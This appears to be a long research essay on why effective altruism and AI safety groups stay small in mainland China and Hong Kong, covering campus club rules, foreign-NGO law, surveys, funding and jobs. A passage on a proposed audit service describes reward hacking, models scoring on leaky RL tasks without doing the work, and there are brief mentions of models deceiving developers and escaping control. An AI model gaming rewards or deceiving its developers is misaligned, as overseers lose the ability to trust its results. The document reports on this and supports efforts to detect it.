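Arghya had about a year and a half's experience of effective altruism before starting the fellowship at New York University (NYU) Shanghai, including an introductory course and an EA Global conference. EA fellowships had already gone well at NYU's campuses in New York and Abu Dhabi. The Shanghai version lasted eight weeks, with readings and videos on one topic each week followed by a discussion. Arghya adapted the usual introductory course to include slightly more research and numbers, because NYU students wanted to know the theory behind a claim. People who finished could call themselves "NYU Shanghai Arete Fellows" and got invitations to other EA projects and networks.

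The advertising left out the vocabulary of effective altruism, partly to attract more people and partly because of where the campus was. After taking advice, Arghya also carefully chose the names, meeting places and wording of emails. A curious applicant or official could still have made the connection quickly, because Harvard and Columbia also use the name "Arete Fellowship" for courses that are openly about effective altruism.

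Arghya published these results for the final semester:

| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Attended all the meetings | 9 of 12 |
| Would definitely recommend the course | 11 of 12 (the other said maybe) |
| Took a trial pledge or the 10 per cent pledge with Giving What We Can | about 4 |
| Went to an EA Global conference | about 3 |
| Became vegetarian | about 3 |
| Strongly considered a career in AI safety | 1 |

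The average satisfaction score was 9.6 out of 10. These figures are good for a student's first attempt, but they probably overstate how much participants liked the course. Arghya sent the exit survey after the school year had ended, and few people answered, with those who had enjoyed the course most being the most likely to respond. It is also unclear which figures came from this survey, because the question about recommending the course has twelve answers, the same as the number of participants.

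The outcomes are also early, and nobody has published a later check on who kept giving or whether the one person interested in AI safety went into the field. The figure of four combines trial pledges, which end after a set period, with 10 per cent pledges, which people take for their whole careers. People who apply for a course on doing good may also have been close to pledging already.

The written answers are more informative than the scores. One participant had started to evaluate popularity and bias in recommendation algorithms. Another now wanted a career that was effective "as well as a lucrative one". When asked what they would change, one participant wanted more about AI, another wanted better organisation, and a third wanted some articles from outside the movement because heavy jargon made the EA ones hard to follow. Arghya had kept that jargon out of the advertising, but participants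 encountered it once they started the readings.

### How the fellowship ended

The group never became an official club. A Student Organizations Committee regulates clubs at NYU Shanghai, and Arghya describes its members as all Chinese nationals with experience only in Chinese institutions. The committee often worked in Chinese, which made students from elsewhere feel left out. Arghya had a friendly meeting with its head, but concerns arose about foreign influence, especially because of the group's strong ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.

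The administration encouraged the group to meet off campus or work with professors, and pressed it to merge with an existing club. Arghya thought joining a philosophy or environmental club, for example, would compromise the mission of effective altruism.

Meanwhile the fellowship kept losing organisers, because students at NYU Shanghai can spend two semesters at the university's other sites and the organisers often did. The university had no single EA community across its campuses that could have planned for these departures or found replacements. Arghya went to New York too. Some fellows offered to carry on the fellowship, but Arghya advised them to get more training through other EA programmes instead, fearing that others would misinterpret what the fellows taught.

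Yet Arghya also writes that they would be willing to continue despite the problems if they were still in Shanghai. The founder evidently did not think the lack of approval made the work impossible.

### What a student society needs

The Ministry of Education's Communist Party group and the Communist Youth League jointly issued the national rules in 2020, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *上海交通大学学生社团建设管理办法* (2020). Shanghai added its own version the same year, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *上海交通大学医学院学生社团建设管理实施细则* (2021) cites it as a basis for the school's rules. An organiser may therefore have to follow national, city and university rules.

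The national rules, available in a university's copy titled *高校学生社团建设管理方法* (2026), place student societies under the leadership of the university's Party committee. To register, a society needs at least 20 enrolled students as founders, a supervising department inside the university and a staff adviser. It must then pass an annual review. The adviser and the supervising department must approve each activity beforehand, and the adviser must also approve publicity. An unregistered society may not hold any activities.

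Several of the grounds for refusal could apply to an EA chapter. A university must reject a society if it is an unapproved member or branch of an outside organisation, if students from several universities founded it together, or if it resembles an existing one on campus. Societies should also stay out of foreign affairs unless the Party committee agrees. Peking University's *北京大学学生社团管理办法* (2019) is more explicit. It bars societies from joining an overseas organisation or becoming a de facto branch of one. It also requires official approval for a foreign student to lead a society, and separate permission for events with guests from abroad.

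The national rules also depend on the type of society. The adviser and main leaders of a volunteering or charity society should be members of the Communist Party, but this condition doesn't apply to academic and technical societies. A university could well classify an effective altruism group as a charity society because it encourages people to donate, while an alignment reading group would fit more naturally under technology.

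Tsinghua makes a similar distinction. Its *共青团清华大学委员会学生课外活动申请与审批管理办法* (2020) covers the activities that the university's Youth League manages. Any talk, forum or salon on philosophy or social science needs the same approval as an event for more than 400 people, and so does a charity collection on campus. A dozen students might therefore need this approval to discuss Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment, but probably not to discuss interpretability, unless they invited a foreign guest or took foreign money.

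These rules also make a group more likely to close through ordinary turnover. Peking University treats a society as dissolved if it does not register at the start of term or goes a whole term without its normal activities. A new leader must usually have been a member for six months. Under the national rules, leaders must have grades in the top half of their class, and nobody can join more than two societies. The EA chapter at the University of Hong Kong seems to have restarted after a lapse, but a Peking University group that lapsed for one term might have to find 20 founders and apply again.

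Registration has advantages too. The national rules require universities to set aside at least 20 yuan (about $3) per student each year for society activities, and to provide space and equipment. A registered society with no foreign sponsor could get a room and a modest budget from its university, similar to what the Centre for Effective Altruism offers elsewhere.

It isn't certain how strictly all this applied to Arghya's group. Joint Chinese-foreign institutions have to use the national rules as a reference, which leaves some room for local variation. NYU Shanghai's *Community Standards Handbook* (2022) calls the university both "an independent Chinese university" and a campus within NYU's global network. The university's current rules are easier to meet in one respect, since *Starting a New Club* requires ten enrolled members, half the number of founders required nationally. Staff assign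 each club an adviser, and the club must attend the Student Organizations Committee's monthly meetings. These requirements may have been different in 2022.

### Separating politics from turnover

The worry about Oxford was political, but it does not show that anyone objected to effective altruism. A university following the national rules would hesitate over any club that looked like the local branch of a foreign organisation, whatever the club believed. The fellowship might have done better if its founders had presented it as a local reading group that used some English texts.

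The pressure to merge could have been routine. National rules forbid two similar societies on one campus, so a committee might tell any new group that discussed ethics to join the philosophy club. Arghya reasonably saw this as a threat to the group's independence, but a merger might also have provided an adviser and members who would still be there after the founder left. The group stayed unofficial partly because its founder valued independence more than approval.

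The fellowship's small size was a separate problem. It had 12 participants, 9 of whom came to every meeting, so it could barely have met NYU Shanghai's current minimum of ten members, and only if nobody went abroad for a semester. An ordinary Chinese university would have required 20 founders.

The departures had nothing to do with politics. Students leave everywhere, and the study-away programme only made them leave sooner. The United Arab Emirates also restricts political activity, yet NYU Abu Dhabi still had a group in the EA Forum's directory in December 2025. But that campus may treat clubs quite differently, and a directory entry does not show how active a group is.

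The founder's advice to the willing fellows is the hardest part to classify. Arghya does not describe an official order to close the group, and the advice was one student's judgement of others' abilities. But Arghya would probably not have given it in New York, where new organisers can learn from their mistakes. So politics can end a group by making its organisers afraid, even if no official acts.

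Turnover probably determined when the fellowship stopped, and politics made it much harder for anyone to take over. NYU Shanghai could help settle the question by publishing how many clubs it rejected in 2022 and 2023. If it rejected many small clubs with no foreign ties, the Oxford connection mattered less than Arghya thought.

### Foreign money and foreign partners

A group that never registers on a campus still has to be careful about money from abroad. The main law is the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2016), which governs overseas non-governmental organisations operating in mainland China. It took effect in January 2017. *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, from the legislative tracker NPC Observer, records an amendment that November. The 2016 text covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, which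 would include a charity in Hong Kong.

Such an organisation has two legal ways to work on the mainland. It can register an office with the police if an official body agrees to sponsor it. Or it can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner, such as a public institution, which normally files the papers 15 days in advance and receives the money in its own bank account. Neither route allows it to recruit members on the mainland.

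Without one of these arrangements, an overseas organisation may not pay a person or group on the mainland to carry out activities on its behalf. The police can ban the activity, confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. People on the mainland who knowingly take part face the same penalties.

A student in Britain can ask a central EA organisation to pay for pizza and books without thinking about the law, but in Shanghai the same request raises a legal question. The answer would depend on what counts as acting on an organisation's behalf. On a plain reading, students who download a free syllabus and buy their own snacks are not acting for anyone. A group that takes a grant, uses the funder's name and reports its attendance to the funder looks much more like a local branch.

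The law therefore makes it harder for the movement to use one of its usual strengths, having more money than student volunteers need, but does much less to stop people from meeting. Money from donors inside China doesn't raise this problem, and the anonymous project says these donors now provide most of its funding. Exchanges between Chinese and foreign schools or academic organisations come under separate rules, so a professor has a more established way to invite a foreign alignment researcher than a reading group does.

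This also affects plans to reach the mainland from Hong Kong. A resident of Shenzhen can cross the border for a talk, but a Hong Kong organisation that paid someone to run a reading group in Shenzhen would need a mainland partner or a registered office.

### Hong Kong's security laws

The national rules on student societies and the law on overseas organisations do not apply in Hong Kong, but the city has two national security laws. The central authorities imposed the first in 2020 against secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign or external forces. The city's legislature passed the second on 19 March 2024, and it took effect on 23 March.

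Brand Hong Kong's *Safeguarding National Security Ordinance* (2024), a government fact sheet, sorts the offences in the 2024 law into five categories: treason, insurrection and sedition, state secrets and espionage, sabotage, and external interference. The last is the most relevant to a group with friends and funders abroad. A person commits it by working with external forces and using improper means, intending to interfere in the affairs of China or Hong Kong.

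By that definition, an informal group that reads an American essay has little to worry about. Policy work is riskier, particularly if a foreign organisation pays for it. AI Safety Hong Kong says it approaches the government only through official consultations, which would be difficult to call improper means. Research on Chinese AI companies could be riskier, because it is an offence to work with external forces to publish a false or misleading statement of fact if the person intends to endanger national security or is reckless about doing so. A group that published a mistaken report with a foreign partner might have to show that it had been careful.

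In its fact sheet, Brand Hong Kong describes the targets of the law as "an extremely small minority" and stresses that ordinary businesses will not break it by accident. But the fact sheet is meant to win support for the law, and its reassurances are mostly for investors, so a student society can learn little from them about how the police would treat it.

The laws have not stopped the groups from organising in public. EA Hong Kong held its summit two years after the 2024 law took effect, and AI Safety Hong Kong launched a month after the summit. The new group's reading sessions attract more people than EA Hong Kong's socials did in 2023. The events cover different subjects, so the comparison can't show that the law had no effect, and nobody has counted the people who stayed away because of it. But it is hard to argue that the law caused a collapse.

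Hong Kong also suggests that politics may not be the only reason mainland groups are small. Its organisers have been able to use the effective altruism name, advertise and take foreign grants since 2015, yet their regular events have stayed small. Even without the mainland's rules, a typical group there might be no larger than EA Hong Kong. Under the present rules, the anonymous project already draws larger crowds than EA Hong Kong, by its own account.

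### What the precautions cost

Neutral advertising seems to be the precaution that hurts recruitment least. It may even have helped Arghya recruit, since "effective altruism" means little to most students and puts some of them off. But it loses people who already know the term. The Shanghai student who searched the public lists, for example, could not have found a group that avoided the movement's name. Some applicants may also feel misled when they learn that the course belongs to a movement, although Arghya reports no such complaint.

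Anonymity is a much greater handicap in raising money from the public. In their appeal on Manifund, the organisers invite readers to write privately if they want to "make sure this is not a scam", which few people giving $50 will do. Other applicants describe their staff and earlier projects, but these organisers could say only in general terms that they had attended several EA conferences, had received money from notable funders and were on good terms with well-known organisations. Members of the public have to take these claims on trust, although a large funder can check them privately.

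Some donors took the organisers' caution as a sign of competence. One gave $75 and wrote that the appeal was "worded carefully enough that I trust you know what you are doing". Another gave $131 and trusted the organisers' local knowledge on contested topics such as animal welfare. But caution can only reassure donors who already believe that China is dangerous for such groups, and a dishonest applicant could write just as carefully.

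Invitation-only networks protect their members by admitting only people whom somebody can vouch for. This helps specialists meet each other but makes it hard to recruit beginners. The Tianxia forum required earlier exposure to AI safety research, so a Chinese undergraduate who had just heard of the field would first have had to find the material somewhere else, probably in English. This rule may help explain why the forum consisted mostly of expatriates.

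Meeting off campus avoids some of a university's control over its rooms, and NYU Shanghai's administration itself suggested it. But the group loses a free room and the passing students who might look in. Eating out in Shanghai was also awkward for Arghya's group, which included vegetarians and people who wanted to become vegan. Most ordinary restaurants had few dishes without any meat, and vegan restaurants cost far more. An unofficial group must also be careful about its name, because the national rules tell universities to take legal action against outsiders who misuse a university's name to run student societies.

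A student group has the best chance of lasting if it works with a professor, who will still be there when the students graduate. But professors have reasons to say no. National rules normally limit an adviser to two societies and require advisers to report problems to the university's Party committee. The supervising department is mainly responsible for the society, and a university that has serious trouble with one faces an investigation. A young lecturer would be taking a risk for somebody else's club, and a cautious one might reasonably ask the students to drop the foreign links and the more provocative readings.

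Dropping readings limits what students learn, which attendance figures don't measure. Will MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* has a chapter on "value lock-in", the danger that one ideology could make itself permanent, perhaps with the help of AI. The chapter opens with the rival schools of thought in ancient China and the first emperor's attempt to suppress them. An organiser in Shanghai could easily decide to skip it. Students would then learn about AI escaping human control but hear much less about people using AI to control everyone else, a risk many effective altruists consider just as serious.

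The students who proposed EA clubs for international high schools took the further precaution of avoiding universities, where they expected closer scrutiny. No official had refused them anything. If many students reason this way, politics keeps the number of university groups down without any recorded refusals.

### Whether AI safety is safer ground

Most of these precautions are about effective altruism and its foreign links, but Chinese officials now discuss AI safety themselves. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's newsletter, reported that Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. Concordia held a forum there on the safety of advanced AI. Speakers included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan. In September, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety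 Governance Framework. The AI regulator's warning about loss of control that month also covered the use of AI to create biological dangers.

Concordia wants people to believe that China takes safety seriously, so the news it selects may be slightly too positive. But it was able to hold a public forum in Shanghai under its own name, with a foreign speaker, at an event the president attended. A student who says at a society fair that advanced AI might escape human control is repeating a concern of the national regulator.

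However, a group's freedom to discuss AI safety may depend on the type of organisation as well as the subject. Concordia is well established, with professional staff and good contacts, and its freedom does not automatically extend to a dozen undergraduates. An independent student group that took money from funders in California could get into trouble even if it read only official Chinese documents. Officials may also welcome research on how to control AI systems but be much less keen on discussion of whether the government should have them.

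The national rules would not prevent students from founding an alignment society with a computer science department as its supervisor. They would need 20 founders, an adviser and a name that described the subject. They could use the Chinese introduction by Ji and colleagues and do without foreign money. The society could be easier to register than an EA chapter, because its leaders would not have to be Party members. If such societies are common, politics has mainly held back the EA label. A shortage of them would more likely mean that students aren't interested or have no time for another club.

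### No documented closures

There is no publicly documented case of the authorities closing, fining or prosecuting an effective altruism, rationalist or AI safety group in mainland China or Hong Kong. The closest case is a university's decision about registration, in which NYU Shanghai did not approve Arghya's club. The club had kept meeting without approval for two semesters, and Arghya mentions no punishment for it.

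The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that mainland groups are safe. An adviser might informally ask a student to stop, and the student would have good reason not to tell anyone. Nobody outside would notice if the most cautious groups disappeared. A forced closure would be much easier to notice in Hong Kong, where organisers publish their names and calendars.

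## Whether interest, money or jobs are lacking

EA Hong Kong's regular events stayed small even though the mainland's rules didn't apply to them, so mainland groups may also be small for ordinary reasons. Perhaps too few students care about the subject, or enough do, but nobody will pay organisers to keep going or students who finish a reading course find no jobs to move on to.

### How worried students are

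Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) asked students at China's two most prestigious universities what they thought about the risks of AI. *Survey* reports 1,028 valid responses, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University. Corvino and Li recruited students through Treehole (树洞), an online forum at each university that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent a random sum of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). They collected WeChat IDs to send the money, which kept anyone from answering twice with the same account. They also checked stated universities and IP addresses to exclude outsiders.

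The sample was not random, and forum readers who volunteer to answer questions about AI may be more interested in it than their classmates. About 60 per cent of respondents were men. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, but an earlier estimate from indirect sources gave the same figure, so the answers were not reweighted.

Most of the students were optimistic: 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 per cent disagreed. The authors compared their results with American polls from 2022 and 2023:

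| Question | Students, April 2024 | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more good than harm | 80% agreed | 35% agreed |
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35.2% for, 43.3% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| The government should regulate AI | 85.3% agreed | 55–82% agreed |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
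| AI could threaten the human race | 17.3% agreed, 63.7% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |

The American figures come from several pollsters who worded their questions differently, so small gaps mean little. Even the large gap in the last row is hard to interpret, because the American pollster asked how likely the threat was, while Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were, then reported how many agreed that AI could pose such a threat. The difference is reversed for everyday life. About 31 per cent of the students worried about how AI might affect their own lives, while 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all, so at most 28 per cent worried more than that.

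The students ranked misaligned AI last among the likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. Effective altruist and AI safety groups still grew up in the United States, so a low ranking can't explain why China has so few.

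### How many people a group needs

A dozen interested people are enough to start a group, whatever the average student thinks. About 178 of the people surveyed (17.3 per cent) saw a possible threat to the human race. Arghya's fellowship at NYU Shanghai had 12 participants, so one in fifteen of those 178 would have filled it. About 361 respondents supported a pause. An alignment course could also recruit students who just find the problem interesting.

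The students took extinction more seriously when they compared it only with other dangers from AI. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, 26.6 per cent, and existential risk came second. Existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, when everyone's full rankings were combined. This suggests that some students ranked it at the top while many others ranked it much lower. An organiser needs only the students who ranked it at the top.

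Surveillance, the students' biggest worry, would be one of the hardest AI risks for a campus society in Beijing to discuss. Loss of control is a subject the university can accept, but fewer students put it first. Some of the apparent lack of interest may therefore be a result of politics, since a group can't advertise the topic that would draw the most people.

Low average concern probably still does the groups some harm, because members' friends are less likely to come along and fewer people might take over when the founder graduates. But student groups in the United States face the same difficulty.

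### How far to trust the answers

Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities don't represent the whole country. Translation was also a problem because "transformative AI" has no natural literal equivalent in Chinese, so they used the more common phrase "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能).

They also worried that people living under an authoritarian government may give whatever answer sounds acceptable, and each respondent had given a WeChat ID. They thought the risk was greatest for two questions with political implications, one about regulation and one about whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. On the second, 60.7 per cent said it would not. Both results match Beijing's stated preferences. Some students may favour regulation of almost anything, so it would help to know how many of them also think the government should regulate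 video games or private tutoring. However, putting surveillance first was not an obvious way to please the authorities, though students may have been thinking of companies rather than the state.

Other Chinese polls cited in the article gave similar results. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled. When the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, which Yi Zeng runs in Beijing, asked a Chinese sample about a six-month pause, 27.4 per cent said they would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 5.65 per cent would pause all research on large models. If these were alternative answers to one question, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the figure for the students. More than 90 per cent wanted an ethics and safety framework to be mandatory for large models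 used in social services.

The age of the student survey is a bigger problem. Many of the respondents will have graduated. A third of respondents did not believe that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans, a view that is much harder to hold after the progress of the past two and a half years. Repeating the survey on the same two forums would cost a few thousand dollars at most and would show whether opinions have changed.

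More recent reporting suggests that the general attitude has lasted. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and distinctly Western. The reporter, Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. Students who are confident that the state could do this could easily be optimistic about AI and still want the government to regulate it, as most of the 2024 sample did.

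A podcast host describes a similar impression from a two-week trip in July 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He found officials and researchers confident that they could contain a dangerous model within their borders. He asked a professor who had published a good deal on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they did not, wondered whether Americans really did, and considered *AI 2027* "too political". Nobody can check these conversations because the host promised not to identify anyone he met, but they suggest that a person can work seriously on AI safety in China without the social habits that EA and rationalist groups spread.

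Some people who do have those habits have also started new activity. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) mentions three recent efforts to bring rationalist writing or AI safety to Chinese readers, including one called Babel Translation. alkjash expects them to run into a deep cynicism about other people's motives, much as Lao Mein did. But alkjash moved to the United States at age four, relies mostly on the views of older immigrants and on Chinese popular media, and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes".

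### Who could pay

A reading course needs very little money, and Arghya does not blame a shortage of funds for the end of the fellowship in Shanghai. Money mainly pays for an organiser's time after graduation, when most student organisers have to stop.

Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, argued in an October 2026 essay that independent safety researchers in China have few career options because there is little philanthropy and few established full-time roles. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes him saying they have "basically no money". It adds that the available figures do not show how much independent groups receive, so his description is an informed judgement.

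China as a whole isn't short of charitable money. According to estimates cited by EconoTimes, Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in cash and goods in 2023. Of that, 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research, though nobody has separated out AI safety's share. One ten-thousandth of the research money, about $200,000, would have covered the largest requests from the anonymous mainland project, AI Governance Exchange and AI Safety Hong Kong combined.

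Small groups are badly placed to get any of this money. Companies gave more than three quarters of the total and individuals only 22 per cent. A company can more easily justify a gift to a well-known university than one to an informal circle of students worried about superintelligence. Corvino argues that the funding structure and the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions. He describes a young charitable sector, which expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and got its main law in 2016. Since a 2023 amendment, that law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

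The Cognitive Revolution's host says that in the United States, a few odd people can persuade one rich patron to fund them and then spend a decade on an unpopular idea. He credits this arrangement with producing nearly all of Western AI safety, and reports that China has no equivalent non-profit sector. The anonymous project says it has rich Chinese donors, but a donor who wants to stay private can't easily inspire others to give.

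Foreign funders face legal obstacles, and some effective altruists also fear that foreign grants would do harm. If Western charities funded AI safety societies at Chinese universities, the government might see a foreign influence operation in a field it considers vital, and then turn against AI safety as a whole. Funders who take this risk seriously might decline to make such grants or make them without publicity. Public grant lists would look much the same either way, so they are a poor guide to how much foreign money has reached the mainland.

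One possible source of funding disappeared in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's wealth had financed the Future Fund, which funded the 2022 translation prize. The collapse probably mattered more to projects that needed salaries, such as translation, than to reading groups. Arghya's fellowship was in its first semester at the time and continued into a second. Former Future Fund applicants could say whether any plan for China depended on the money.

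Some people are now trying to earn money from AI companies instead. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026), who say they created one of the largest AI safety communities in China, propose to check the reinforcement learning tasks that data vendors sell to Chinese AI developers. A model attempts these tasks and receives a score, and if a task is badly built, the model can learn to get the score without doing the work. CMLKevin and Sun write that two thirds of the tasks Xiaomi released with one model had leaks in their Git logs, which record past changes to the code. Their staff would work inside the companies, alongside the existing safety teams, to find and repair such faults.

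A company might pay for this because broken tasks also make its models worse. It has less reason to pay for a reading group or for research that benefits everyone. The two organisers are still asking for donations as well as investment. Their post is a pitch to possible funders, so it may overstate how much companies want the service.

### How much research there is now

Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced AI has grown enormously since 2023. Concordia has counted it several times. The first two rows below come from *The State of AI Safety in China*, its 2024 report, and the last two from EconoTimes' summary of the 2026 edition:

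| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
| The six months to May 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | around 36 | not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The number of groups fell in 2024 because Concordia raised its standard. Under the new rule, a key group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors (usually the people who guide the work) on three or more papers about the safety of advanced AI. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four new ones.

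If the 2026 edition used the same rule, part of the rise to 28 came from the growth in publishing, because when nearly four times as many papers appear each month, more supervisors will reach three papers even if nobody founds a new laboratory. The number of papers is therefore a better sign of growth, though it counts a paper on making chatbots harder to trick the same as one on models that deceive their developers. The Cognitive Revolution calls the rise since 2023 "more than tenfold", starting from a couple of papers a month, but it is a little under tenfold when measured from Concordia's average of six.

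Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. In 2024 most of the groups were in Beijing and Shanghai, where one would expect to find student societies.

In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub. Speakers at the launch hoped it would match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where AI safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. They also planned to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. The Cognitive Revolution's host, who attended the launch, found no report of it in English. A new centre at China's most prominent technical university can therefore go unnoticed abroad, and a reading group on the same campus certainly could too.

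The state has also set up new bodies, including the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 alongside a summit in Paris. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it pivotal for China's governance of advanced AI but expect substantial domestic challenges. Because it is made up of leading experts, it probably has few openings for beginners.

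Standards work may create more jobs. *AI Safety in China #26* describes an official group that first met on 31 March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The group's vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A few days later, the national cybersecurity standards committee published its priorities for the year, which included the safety of AI agents. Someone has to write and test such standards, but bodies like these may prefer recruits with a background in computer security to those who have taken an alignment course.

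### Whether there are jobs

There are more AI safety jobs than in 2023, but probably still few. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. That would make 45 to 90 people across the nine leading companies whose releases the research firm SemiAnalysis recently reviewed. In May 2023, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people had AI safety jobs in the whole country. Both figures are guesses by people who want the field to grow, and they may cover different kinds of work, so they show the increase only roughly.

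The companies' published tests also suggest small teams. SemiAnalysis found a safety result for only 31 of the 857 models the nine companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases had one by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. They also have to satisfy regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, so they must employ people to check their models' output. Those employees might describe their job as AI 安全 without working on loss of control.

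ByteDance's new department shows how hard it is to count AI safety jobs from outside a company. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside the division that runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It reportedly grew out of a data team that dates from 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data for ByteDance's models. Many of its staff may therefore do much the same work as before, even though the department's name now includes "safety".

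A company with five to ten safety staff can't take many new graduates each year. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders want their senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and that companies see anything that slows development as too expensive. This leaves junior staff with few experienced people to learn from.

Most of the other options require considerable preparation. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* suggests technical research, advising an AI company on safety policy, working at a think tank, and advising on translation and publishing. It warns that success in these roles depends heavily on experience and networking, which someone who has just finished an eight-week reading course lacks.

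Universities are the main exception, because they take on new doctoral students every year. If each of the 20 university groups admitted three a year to work on safety, there would be 60 places, more than a handful of student societies could fill. But students at Tsinghua or Peking University can apply to supervisors directly, and a good record in machine learning will help them more than a reading group certificate. Student groups in Britain and the United States can introduce members to non-profits that are hiring. The mainland has so few of these non-profits that student groups there have less to offer ambitious students.

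A shortage of jobs may have held groups back in 2023. Jobs have appeared since then, but with employers that don't recruit through the groups, which could explain why the research grew almost tenfold while the visible groups stayed small. Students who want to work on policy or organising rather than write code have gained the least.

CMLKevin and Sun may have found a way around this by teaching people who already have jobs. They say their students are often employees of AI companies, who don't need the course to lead to a job and can apply it at work immediately. Unlike university students, they also don't leave at graduation. The post gives no figures for how many people have enrolled or how many later moved to safety work.

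## Where members went

No published study follows the members of these groups after they leave. The evidence consists of biographies, staff pages and organisers' remarks, which overrepresent people who stayed in the field. AI safety organisations publish their researchers' biographies, but departures to other fields usually go unrecorded. Biographies also rarely mention student groups, so it is usually unclear whether someone working in Chinese AI safety belonged to one. Only a few organisers have publicly described their own involvement.

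### Concordia, the universities and the companies

Brian Tse, who helped start the Hong Kong group in 2015, is one of those few. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Besides running Concordia, he advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to *Brian Tse* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with which he is affiliated. His case is hard to generalise to ordinary members because he helped found the group and then founded his own employer.

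Others reached Concordia by different routes. Kwan Yee Ng studied international relations in London and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. She then worked at Peking University, where she also took a master's degree, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Boshen Li co-wrote the 2024 student survey. Jamestown Foundation's *Boshen Li* describes him as a master's student in philosophy at Peking University who had interned at Concordia and at the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. So a student in Beijing could get experience in the field without going abroad. In *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, an advertisement for a part-time post, Concordia asked for someone who would spend at least 70 per cent of the year in its Beijing office.

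The university laboratories mostly recruit people with ordinary academic careers. According to the Berggruen Institute, Yaodong Yang earned his first degree in China, then was an assistant professor at King's College London and a principal researcher at Huawei in Britain before he led alignment work at Peking University. 80,000 Hours recommends similar preparation, in any country: attending a leading graduate school, publishing at the main AI conferences and perhaps working at a large company. It also advises beginners to choose a laboratory that already works on safety, whereas a senior researcher can join any well-funded laboratory and start a safety project there.

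Organisers who publicly describe moving from one of these groups to a Chinese AI company are harder to find. In the public examples, Jeffery Wang left policy research at ByteDance to help start AI Governance Exchange, and CMLKevin and Sun teach people who already work at the companies. Relevant jobs at these companies may not look like alignment jobs from outside. 80,000 Hours points to the policy research institutes inside Tencent and Alibaba, and to compliance posts with titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel", which DeepSeek has advertised. It warns that a safety researcher will struggle to change a company whose leaders don't already care about the risks, and may just help it build more powerful systems sooner.

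Citizenship also matters, and 80,000 Hours thinks it matters most in work close to the Chinese government, which includes AI governance research at most think tanks and universities. Candidates with degrees from Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin University, preferably in a technical subject, have the best chance of getting the most influential posts. Expatriates, who by several accounts made up most of the early EA forums, were therefore badly placed to get the jobs with the most direct influence on policy. They have better prospects in technical work, where Chinese employers have been trying to attract foreigners. Since October 2025, the new K visa has let foreign scientists and engineers stay longer and work more flexibly.

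### Between China and the West, and out of the field

Other people work on contacts between Chinese and foreign researchers. The Safe AI Forum develops proposals for cooperation on the risks of advanced AI, mainly between China and the United States. It began as a project under FAR.AI, a research organisation, and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to a FAR.AI profile of Isabella Duan, one of its researchers. Duan studied in London and Chicago, co-founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, and interned at Google DeepMind and GovAI. Her career is a publicly documented example of moving from starting a campus organisation to a job in the field, though the campus was in the United States.

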